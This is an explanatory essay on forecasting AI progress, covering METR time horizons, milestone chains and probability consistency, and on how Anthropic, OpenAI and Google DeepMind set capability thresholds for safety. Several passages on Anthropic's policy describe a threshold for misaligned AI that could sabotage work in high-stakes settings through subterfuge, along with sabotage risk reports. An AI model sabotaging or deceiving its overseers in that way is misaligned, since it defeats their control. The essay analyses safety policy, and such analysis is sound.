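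Estimates of how fast AI is improving can depend heavily on the scale used to measure it. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and estimated that the company's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a composite index since October 2025, up from about 15 before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese account of the findings, gives the speed-up as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Every variant shows faster progress, but the size of the speed-up ranges from slight to very large.

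METR also guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up came from AI itself. On the central estimate, AI would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the speed of progress, making it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives about 1.1 times at the bottom of METR's range and 2.5 at the top. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge which figure is closest.

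### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a set success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure to express AI capabilities in human terms. METR mostly hires skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve:

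chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^α]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%), and α sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If α is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, and the model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon |
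|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. By May 2026, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a new set of tasks, some much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes both the figure for Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months to this update.

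Horizons have grown faster than some well-informed people expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. Astra's horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, reached that upper figure months before the end of the year, though on a different set of tasks.

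These time horizons are not proportional to capability. If they were, Lewis points out, the step from Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a greater advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon. On METR's earlier tasks, the horizon roughly doubled with each additional 6% of tasks completed.

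Equal steps on a logarithmic axis aren't equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

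Models don't complete every task shorter than their horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model's horizon can also fall when the model improves at some tasks, even though improvement should never lower a system's result. Lewis found that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at all the short tasks it failed, its estimated 50% horizon would have been about 25% lower. The extra successes would make the fitted curve steeper, so it would fall to 50% at a shorter task length.

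### How horizons differ between domains

METR's original tasks are computer-graded and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a thousandfold difference is ten doublings, or three years. Two levels that require a day's work in different fields could therefore arrive years apart, even if AI improves at the same rate in both.

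If a horizon is wrong by a factor of k, the same conversion makes the predicted date wrong by log₂(k) doublings. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 shifts the predicted date by 1.2 doublings, or about four months.

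The difference between test tasks and real work is much larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from the Epoch index with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If both kinds of horizon double every 3.6 months, real work lags the inferred horizons by about a year and a half. OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than that between June and October, so the lag is probably longer.

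Astra's results on freelance work are consistent with this. It completed only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, even though they are on average shorter than its horizon. A forecaster who used the horizon to predict when AI could act on a user's behalf for several days would have expected Astra to do far better.

Work that needs judgment is even harder to place on this axis. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Forecasters can use a few broad grades like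 these to rank models, but not to extrapolate a rate of improvement.

### What horizon does a level need?

Even a perfect trend gives a date for a level only after someone decides which value counts as reaching it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he required for Automated Coder from three years to one year because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. With his four-month doubling time, that change moves the date forward by about six months. By August the group thought it unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to Automated Coder.

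Because such levels are far off, forecasts of them are also very sensitive to the doubling time. The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon that takes four months to double.

| Each doubling takes | Months to a working year (2,000 hours) | Months to 100 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 28 | 89 |
| the same time | 23 | 49 |
| 10% less than the last | 18 | 29 |

In the bottom row, the shrinking doubling times add up to 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. *AI Futures Model* includes a parameter for this effect, on the reasoning that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes this choice because changing that one parameter could move Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

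### Chains of milestones

The AI Futures Project forecasts five milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | can replace an AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | can fully automate AI research and development |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
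| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Some of this order follows from the definitions. An AI that fully automates AI research must also do the coding, so the second milestone implies the first. But an AI could be far ahead of every human researcher and still be worse than top lawyers at law, or match top experts in every field without being far ahead of anyone in research. Neither the third nor the fourth milestone implies the other, so their order is a prediction. The definitions of the third and fifth also require measuring one gap as twice another, which Lewis thinks existing scales can't do.

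The wording of a milestone also matters. By August, the group was defining Automated Coder by whether a company would rather give up its human engineers than its AI. A company might choose to keep the AI because it does most of the work very quickly, even if it can't do some parts at all. The definition is therefore compensatory, and a model could meet it without replacing the entire coding staff. A forecaster who used the two definitions interchangeably could announce that the first milestone had arrived while the ability needed for the second was still missing.

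The step from the first milestone to the second depends on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Research taste need not develop after coding skill. Suppose AI is developing both now and will master coding in 24 months and research taste in 30. It will have both in 30 months, but a forecaster who treated them as consecutive steps would add the two times and predict 54. If AI instead mastered research taste in 18 months, it would have both in 24, and the gap between the two milestones would disappear.

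The group's model allows for this overlap. Research taste improves throughout, and if it is ahead of coding when Automated Coder arrives, the second stage is shorter. Early research taste could also make Automated Coder arrive sooner, because choosing better experiments speeds up all AI research. METR's simpler model does not separate the two skills, so it needs no assumption about which comes first, but it can't predict how long progress will take after AI automates research.

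Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). They took METR's findings at Anthropic to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

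In the model runs that matched the faster pace, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, and AI's research taste typically already matched that of a median researcher in September 2026. The surprisingly fast pace in these runs therefore comes partly from a later ability, research taste, arriving early. METR's results on evaluation design are evidence against this, since a median researcher would presumably produce some useful designs. Simpler extrapolations that do not depend on those model runs gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

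### When one forecast limits another

If reaching level B implies having reached level A, then B can't be more likely than A by any date:

P(B by date t) ≤ P(A by date t)

If reaching one milestone implies having reached another, forecasts for the two can be checked against each other. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. All three now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If that milestone implies full automation of coding, they must also think that coding will probably be automated by the end of 2027. Lifland's median for Automated Coder would then be at least two years earlier than it was in August.

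If a higher level can arrive without a lower one, a forecaster can coherently give the higher level a greater probability. Suppose a forecaster gives OpenAI's Level 3 (agents) a 50% chance of arriving by some date, and thinks Level 4 (innovators) is 80% likely by then if Level 3 has arrived and 60% likely if it hasn't. If Level 4 required Level 3, its probability would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. Allowing Level 4 to arrive without Level 3 adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, for a total of 70%, which is higher than the 50% for Level 3.

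Expert surveys have produced dates that contradict the order implied by the milestones' definitions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 when defined as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 when defined as machines being able to do the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second milestone should come no later than the first. Respondents may have thought that a job involves more than its separate tasks. Their answers also depended heavily on whether the question asked for the probability by a given year or the year in which a given probability would be reached. Both forecasts are now out of date, but they show that the choice of milestone can affect a forecast more than any disagreement about the pace of AI.

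### Levels that need several abilities

The chance of reaching a level by a certain date depends on whether the level requires all of a set of abilities or any one of them. Suppose three abilities each have an 80% chance of arriving by that date, and the three are independent. A level that requires all three has a 51% chance of being reached by then (0.8³), while a level that requires any one of them has a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³).

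Positive correlation brings the two figures closer together. In a simple model, there is a probability c that the three abilities arrive together or not at all, and otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two of them is then c.

| Relation between the three abilities | Chance of all three | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| never more than one missing | 40% | 100% |
| independent | 51% | 99% |
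| correlation of 0.5 | 66% | 90% |
| all arrive together or not at all | 80% | 80% |

Correlation matters even more when a level requires many abilities. With an 80% chance of having each of ten abilities, the chance of having them all is 11% if they are independent and 45% if their correlation is 0.5.

The forecast depends on whether an early date for one ability makes an early date for another more likely. Faster AI research would bring many abilities forward together, while a decision to concentrate on coding could bring coding forward and delay the rest. Correlations between benchmark scores can't be used directly in this calculation because they measure whether models that are good at one thing are also good at another.

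Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a level that requires nearly every ability. In November the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Suppose it requires ten abilities, all equally likely to arrive in time. If they were independent, each would need a 90% chance for the joint forecast to be 35%, and a 96% chance for it to be 65%. If they were perfectly correlated, each would need only 35% or 65%. Whatever the correlation, anyone who accepts the joint forecast must give every required ability at least as high a chance. So someone who gives AI only a 20% chance of matching top experts at negotiation before 2028 can't give the whole milestone 35%, unless negotiation is among the few tasks excluded by "virtually all" in the level's definition.

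A single system also has to combine the abilities, so forecasts based on the best result in each field tend to give dates that are too early.

### Separate dates for separate abilities

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which built the four-axis index, avoids the problem of combining abilities by projecting each one separately. At the end of August 2026, it took the record-setting models on each axis, measured their rate of improvement over the previous year and a half, and extended it in a straight line. Only Fluid Intelligence and Agentic Capabilities had enough recent data and still had human groups that models hadn't passed. The lab placed people differently on the axes across its ten runs, and these dates come from the majority of six.

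| Ability | Models reach | Models pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | domain experts by spring 2027 | top performers by mid-2028 |
| Agentic Capabilities | skilled generalists in about August 2026 | committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |

Even these six runs have wide 95% ranges, which extend as late as 2035. The straight lines also assume that gaining a point of ability takes as long at the top of the scale as lower down.

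These projections give very different dates for "expert-level AI", depending on how the axes are combined. If expert level on any one axis is enough, it arrived in 2023, when models passed every human group on the science axis. Requiring expert level on every axis moves the date to 2027 or later, because Fluid Intelligence is projected to get there last. The date when all the abilities have arrived should be later than the latest date projected for any one of them, unless the abilities are closely linked. For example, if two independent abilities each have a 50% chance of arriving by spring 2027, there is only a 25% chance that both will have arrived by then.

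### Replacing "Level N by year Y"

Lewis advises people to "deflate to specifics", which for a forecaster means predicting results that someone could check. "AI will reach Level 3 by 2028" leaves out most of what a reader would need to do so. A better forecast states:

- which test represents the ability, and what share of it a system must pass;
- whether one system has to do everything, and with what tools, budget and human help;
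- the probability by several dates, instead of a single year;
- the probability of each ability separately, and of the required combination;
- whether the forecast assumes that companies and governments do not deliberately slow development.

For example, a forecaster could replace the claim about Level 3 with a 70% chance that, by the end of 2027, one publicly available model will complete at least half of the Remote Labor Index projects without human help. The forecaster could add a 60% chance that the same model will solve a named open problem in mathematics, and a 50% chance that it will do both. These invented numbers imply a 10% chance of a skipped level, in which the model solves the problem but can't do the projects. They also imply a 20% chance of the reverse and a 20% chance of neither. Readers can score this forecast without first agreeing on what level the model has reached.

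## Setting capability thresholds for safety decisions

A capability threshold is a stated ability, or effect of AI, that calls for stronger safety measures once a system reaches it. A badly placed threshold can lead a developer to release a dangerous system without safeguards, or to spend months guarding against a harm that the system could not cause. A cut-off on a single overall score can lead to both errors when systems are much better at some tasks than at others.

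### Why one cut-off fails

Suppose a harm requires two abilities, a and b, each scored from 0 to 10. Only a system that scores at least 7 on a and at least 4 on b can cause it. A regulator who wants a simple rule flags every system with a mean score of 6 or more.

| Score on a | Score on b | Mean | Flagged? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 6.5 | yes | no |
| 7 | 4 | 5.5 | no | yes |

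The first system's strength in a offsets its weakness in b in the mean, but not in its ability to cause the harm. Moving the cut-off reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. If scores are whole numbers, 28 of the 121 possible profiles are dangerous.

| Cut-off for the mean | Profiles flagged | Harmless profiles flagged | Dangerous profiles missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 55 | 27 | 0 |
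| 6 | 45 | 18 | 1 |
| 8.5 | 10 | 0 | 18 |

Different weights don't help either. Let w be the weight on a, and 1 − w the weight on b. The dangerous system at (7, 4) has a higher weighted mean than the harmless one at (10, 3) only if w is below 1/4, and a higher one than the harmless system at (6, 10) only if w is above 6/7. No weight meets both conditions, so no weighted average can separate the dangerous systems from the harmless ones.

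If the scores are exact, a rule with a separate minimum for each ability makes no errors here. To allow for tests that underestimate a system by a point, the regulator could lower the minimums to 6 and 3. The rule would then flag all 28 dangerous profiles and 12 harmless ones. Those 12 false alarms are still fewer than the 27 from the mean rule that catches every dangerous profile.

Separate minimums fail when there is another route to the same harm. Suppose a system that scores at least 9 on a can use a tool to make up for a weak b, and so needs only 2 on b. The system at (10, 3) is then dangerous. The regulator can list the least capable dangerous profiles, here (7, 4) and (9, 2), and flag every system that scores at least as high as one of them on both a and b. But someone has to think of each route before it can be listed. The crude mean happened to flag (10, 3), which is one reason to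 keep an overall measure as a backup.

The list also assumes that a dangerous system stays dangerous as it improves, but some abilities make a system safer. In the DeepMind researchers' example, a model that learns chemical engineering before ethical reasoning may go through a dangerous period that it would avoid if it learned them in the other order. Models trained in either order could end with the same profile, and even pass through the same overall scores on the way. A developer therefore needs to test models during development as well as at the end.

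### Training compute in the law

Some laws set thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, instead of for capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, with extra duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

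A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, an early recognition that a specialized model can be dangerous without being generally capable. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Compute predicts a model's general level fairly well, because larger models trained on more data tend to be better at nearly everything. It predicts much less well which tasks a model will be better or worse at. Two developers could use the same amount of compute to train models with opposite strengths, and a limit on compute would apply equally to both.

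The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient in a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^25 operations could match one trained with 10^26 operations about two years earlier, so a fixed compute threshold would miss increasingly capable models. Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it reason for longer. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model.

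Compute thresholds are still a reasonable way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, but it learns the model's abilities only afterwards. Officials can check the compute figure against records of chips and electricity, and a model can't lower it by doing badly on a test. The thresholds also spare universities and small companies, which can't afford such large training runs.

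The AI Act treats it roughly this way and provides a remedy for each kind of error. A developer above the limit can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, which would help the harmless system at (10, 3). The Commission can also designate a model below the limit on other grounds, such as benchmark results or number of users, which would let it catch the dangerous one at (7, 4).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also used compute as a filter. It required comprehensive testing if a model represented at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also counts better algorithms. It required the same after six months of accumulated improvements, because Anthropic had no good way to measure their effect. Neither condition determined which safeguards the model needed.

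### Anthropic moves its levels from models to safeguards

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, graded whole models by AI Safety Level (ASL) and used the same numbers for the safeguards they needed. A model could reach ASL-3 by substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse or by showing an early ability to operate and copy itself without help. These are very different dangers, and the level did not distinguish between them.

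Anthropic later concluded that autonomy at the level it had first considered did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, required only more testing and faster preparation of safeguards when a model reached that level. Anthropic also stopped using ASL numbers for models and kept them for groups of safeguards, which it said would let it match safeguards to specific capabilities instead of broad categories of model.

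In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. Its reason was that "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

Version 2.2, from May 2025, had separate thresholds for weapons and for AI research. It also separated deployment safeguards, which limit misuse, from security safeguards, which protect the model from theft.

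| Threshold | Ability, in brief | Deployment safeguards | Security safeguards | Case that misalignment risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use certain weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | not required |
| CBRN-4 | substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected | not required |
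| AI R&D-4 | fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | no upgrade specified | ASL-3 | required |
| AI R&D-5 | dramatically accelerate AI progress | no upgrade specified | at least ASL-4 | expected |

AI R&D-4 called for ASL-3 security, despite the 4 in its name. Its safeguards also can't be ranked against those for CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The CBRN-3 safeguards protect more strongly against misuse, while those for AI R&D-4 include a written case that the model won't cause harm by pursuing goals of its own. The safeguards as a whole therefore form a partial order, like the systems they apply to.

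This arrangement allows for skipped levels. Reaching a threshold usually moved a model up one ASL standard, but Anthropic could move it up two or more. Whenever Anthropic upgraded a model to ASL-3, it had to check that the model did not need ASL-4. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having passed that threshold. This rule matters most for uneven systems, whose results on one test don't reliably predict their results on another.

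Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks as a capability to investigate, but set no threshold and specified no safeguards for them. A model with exceptional cyber abilities but ordinary results elsewhere would have triggered an ongoing assessment rather than a fixed set of safeguards.

### Arguments for safety instead of levels

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, was still Anthropic's current version in early December. It has four thresholds:

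- helping people with basic technical training to produce known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage;
- replacing the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones;
- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, where sabotage could make a later catastrophe much more likely;
- automated research in fields where very fast progress could threaten international security.

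At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control. It suggests what the argument will probably need, such as monitoring or protection against theft, but no longer assigns a numbered set of safeguards to future capabilities. Anthropic says it made this change because specific lists of controls proved "overly rigid". It still uses AI Safety Level (ASL) numbers to describe the protections on its existing models.

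The threshold for expert help focuses on the ability that potential attackers lack. A model may be worse than a specialist at many parts of the work and still be dangerous if the attackers can already do those parts. An average across the whole subject would hide this. The two weapons thresholds also concern different users, so a model might not reach the lower one first. It could in principle replace a specialist on an expert team but be a poor guide for a beginner. In practice, Anthropic judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, and described that judgment as somewhat uncertain (*System Card*, 2026).

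A misaligned AI system reaches the threshold only when three conditions hold: people rely heavily on it, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A capability level alone can't identify this threshold, because the first two conditions depend on how people use the system. A developer can keep a capable model below the threshold by limiting its access, while a weaker model with more access can cross it.

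### How the AI research threshold changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two steps in March 2025. The first, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. The second, AI R&D-5, was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. An AI with uneven abilities could reach the second step before the first, although the opposite order seems more natural. For example, it might write code and run experiments extremely fast but be unable to judge which results to trust. Such an AI could not fully replace a junior researcher, but it could greatly speed up a laboratory whose staff supplied that judgment.

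Full automation requires a system to be good enough at every necessary task, while acceleration allows strength at some tasks to make up for weakness at others. If a scale places an automation requirement below an acceleration requirement, a system is especially likely to meet the higher one without meeting the lower one.

The first step was also hard to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy replaced the two steps. Version 3.4 calls for a similar argument about sabotage at its threshold for misaligned AI, so this protection no longer depends on a model matching a junior researcher.

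In version 3.4, Anthropic considers the research threshold met in either of two ways:

- **Substitution:** its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- **Acceleration:** it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

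An either/or test does not assume which capability comes first. Anthropic has limited its evaluations to AI research for now, partly because that work suits current systems and is easier to assess than research in other fields. It also argued that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

The wording has changed twice since February. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year, which readers could take to mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress, which is a much higher bar than doubling productivity. In Anthropic's example of ordinary growth, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two of those years into one, so effective compute would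 grow 81-fold. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

Researchers would need to become even more productive, because they also need compute to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. Tripling that rate then takes nine times as much labor. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, or perhaps ten allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find. Under the same assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by about 40% and overall progress by only about 20%. The misreading would therefore have triggered the threshold much earlier.

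In July, Anthropic also decided that AI would not meet the threshold if it made progress much faster than it would be without AI, but other obstacles kept the overall pace from rising. In that case, the existing trend might continue instead of accelerating. The threshold is meant to capture the beginning of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI at a growing rate. Anthropic acknowledged that this had been difficult to turn into a workable test.

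### The November 2026 determination

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts how quickly Anthropic's statements about this threshold changed in the autumn of 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In early November, it warned in an amended prospectus for a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, the company judged, with uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day, another amendment disclosed a determination that Anthropic had met it, based on expected progress rather than observations of current models.

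The two judgments are compatible because one is about a particular model and the other is about the pace of progress across models. The policy allows Anthropic to act on what it expects as well as what it observes. This makes sense because, as Zinner points out, an acceleration shows up in benchmark trends only after the research behind it is complete, so a company that waited for the trends might act too late. Anthropic disclosed that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

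Outside evidence did not settle when Anthropic crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the private report, just short of double. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, interpreted METR's later findings to mean that Anthropic had crossed it by early November.

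This may be a real case of a skipped level. On the old two-step scale, Anthropic would be at or near AI R&D-5 (dramatic acceleration). Yet in September Anthropic had described Mythos 5.1 as much less capable than its human researchers and engineers, and METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Neither judgment settles whether the models could do an entry-level researcher's whole job, so it is unclear whether AI R&D-4 came first. Under the either/or test, Anthropic did not have to answer that question before acting.

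Because the determination is about expected progress, it leaves unclear when some of the policy's commitments begin. These commitments depend on Anthropic having a "highly capable" model, its term for one that has crossed the threshold. For example, at least one outside reviewer must assess a risk report that covers such a model and omits important information. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic has not said that any existing model has crossed the threshold, and Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications".

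Expectations are also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic had already redacted most of METR's key evidence, and the prospectus did not specify which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. An early warning is useful even when the evidence is uncertain, but a company that can cite private forecasts to declare that it has met a threshold could also cite them to explain why it has not.

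### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers also set thresholds by domain, but the domains and the number of steps vary. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two steps, High and Critical, in each of three domains. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, with only one in most domains.

| Domain | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
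|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 2 steps | 1 step, also covering nuclear and radiological weapons | 2 steps |
| Cyberattacks | 2 steps | 1 step | none |
| AI research | 2 steps | 2 thresholds on separate scales | 1 threshold, met in either of two ways |
| Harmful manipulation | none | 1 step | none |
| Misaligned AI | topics for research, without steps | 2 exploratory steps | 1 threshold |

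OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had four grades per domain and took the highest grade in any domain as the model's overall score. The 2025 version drops the two lowest grades, leaving High for models that could increase existing risks of severe harm and Critical for models that could create unprecedented ones. High calls for adequate safeguards before release, and Critical also calls for them during development. The 2025 version also keeps the domains separate, so GPT-6 Astra's capability in the other two domains can't be inferred from its Critical rating for cybersecurity.

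If a model met OpenAI's Critical standard without meeting the High one, it would still need both sets of safeguards, because the requirements for Critical include those for High. A company can make its safeguards cumulative in this way even if abilities don't arrive in order, but it must still test for the higher level separately. If its staff looked for Critical abilities only after finding High ones, they could miss a model that had only the Critical ones.

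Google DeepMind puts its two AI research thresholds on separate scales. One is for AI that has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, and the other is for AI that can fully automate the work of any team of AI researchers at Google at roughly comparable cost. Both are called "level 1", so the names don't imply that acceleration must come first. The recommended security is stronger for automation (level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND) than for acceleration (level 3), so a model that reached automation first would go straight to level 4.

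The three companies also disagree about how much acceleration is dangerous. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, like Anthropic's, can be met in either of two ways. The model must be a superhuman research scientist, or it must produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic requires only a doubling of the pace, and Google DeepMind gives no figure. A speed-up of two and a half times could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold and perhaps Google DeepMind's, but not OpenAI's Critical one. Even within a single domain, crossing the AI research threshold means different things at different companies.

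### How flexible should a threshold be?

Anthropic's early experience supports some flexibility. Its first policy required evaluations every three months, which Anthropic found led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. The policy also required a sixfold safety margin in effective compute between tested models and a dangerous capability, but researchers couldn't predict capabilities well enough to set one. Tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early. These problems are worse for systems with uneven abilities, because nobody knows in advance which combination will appear.

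Anthropic had a second reason for the 2026 rewrite, unrelated to how capabilities are structured. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping its own risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It therefore separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if others don't.

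The AI commentator thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But revising a promise can still harm the people who trusted it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits at the automated-research threshold to pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap, which is weaker than a promise to stop until safeguards are ready.

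The repeated changes to the research threshold are also concerning, because both revisions excluded readings under which Anthropic would have reached it sooner. A developer could use such clarifications to keep moving a threshold so that its models never reach it. In November, however, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on expected progress, even though its newest model fell short, which is evidence that it wasn't doing this. Both clarifications also had sensible reasons, but outsiders can't be sure that future ones will.

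The choice of domains can matter more than the wording of any one threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August risk report, thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyber risks out of its main threats. thezvi understands the argument that these risks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves but thinks the company needs to address them anyway. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have cyber thresholds, and OpenAI's first Critical rating was in that domain. Anthropic does evaluate cyber abilities and restrict some uses of its models, so it has some protections even though its policy leaves cyber risks out. But a threshold written in advance would make it easier for outsiders to check whether those protections had kept up with the models' abilities.

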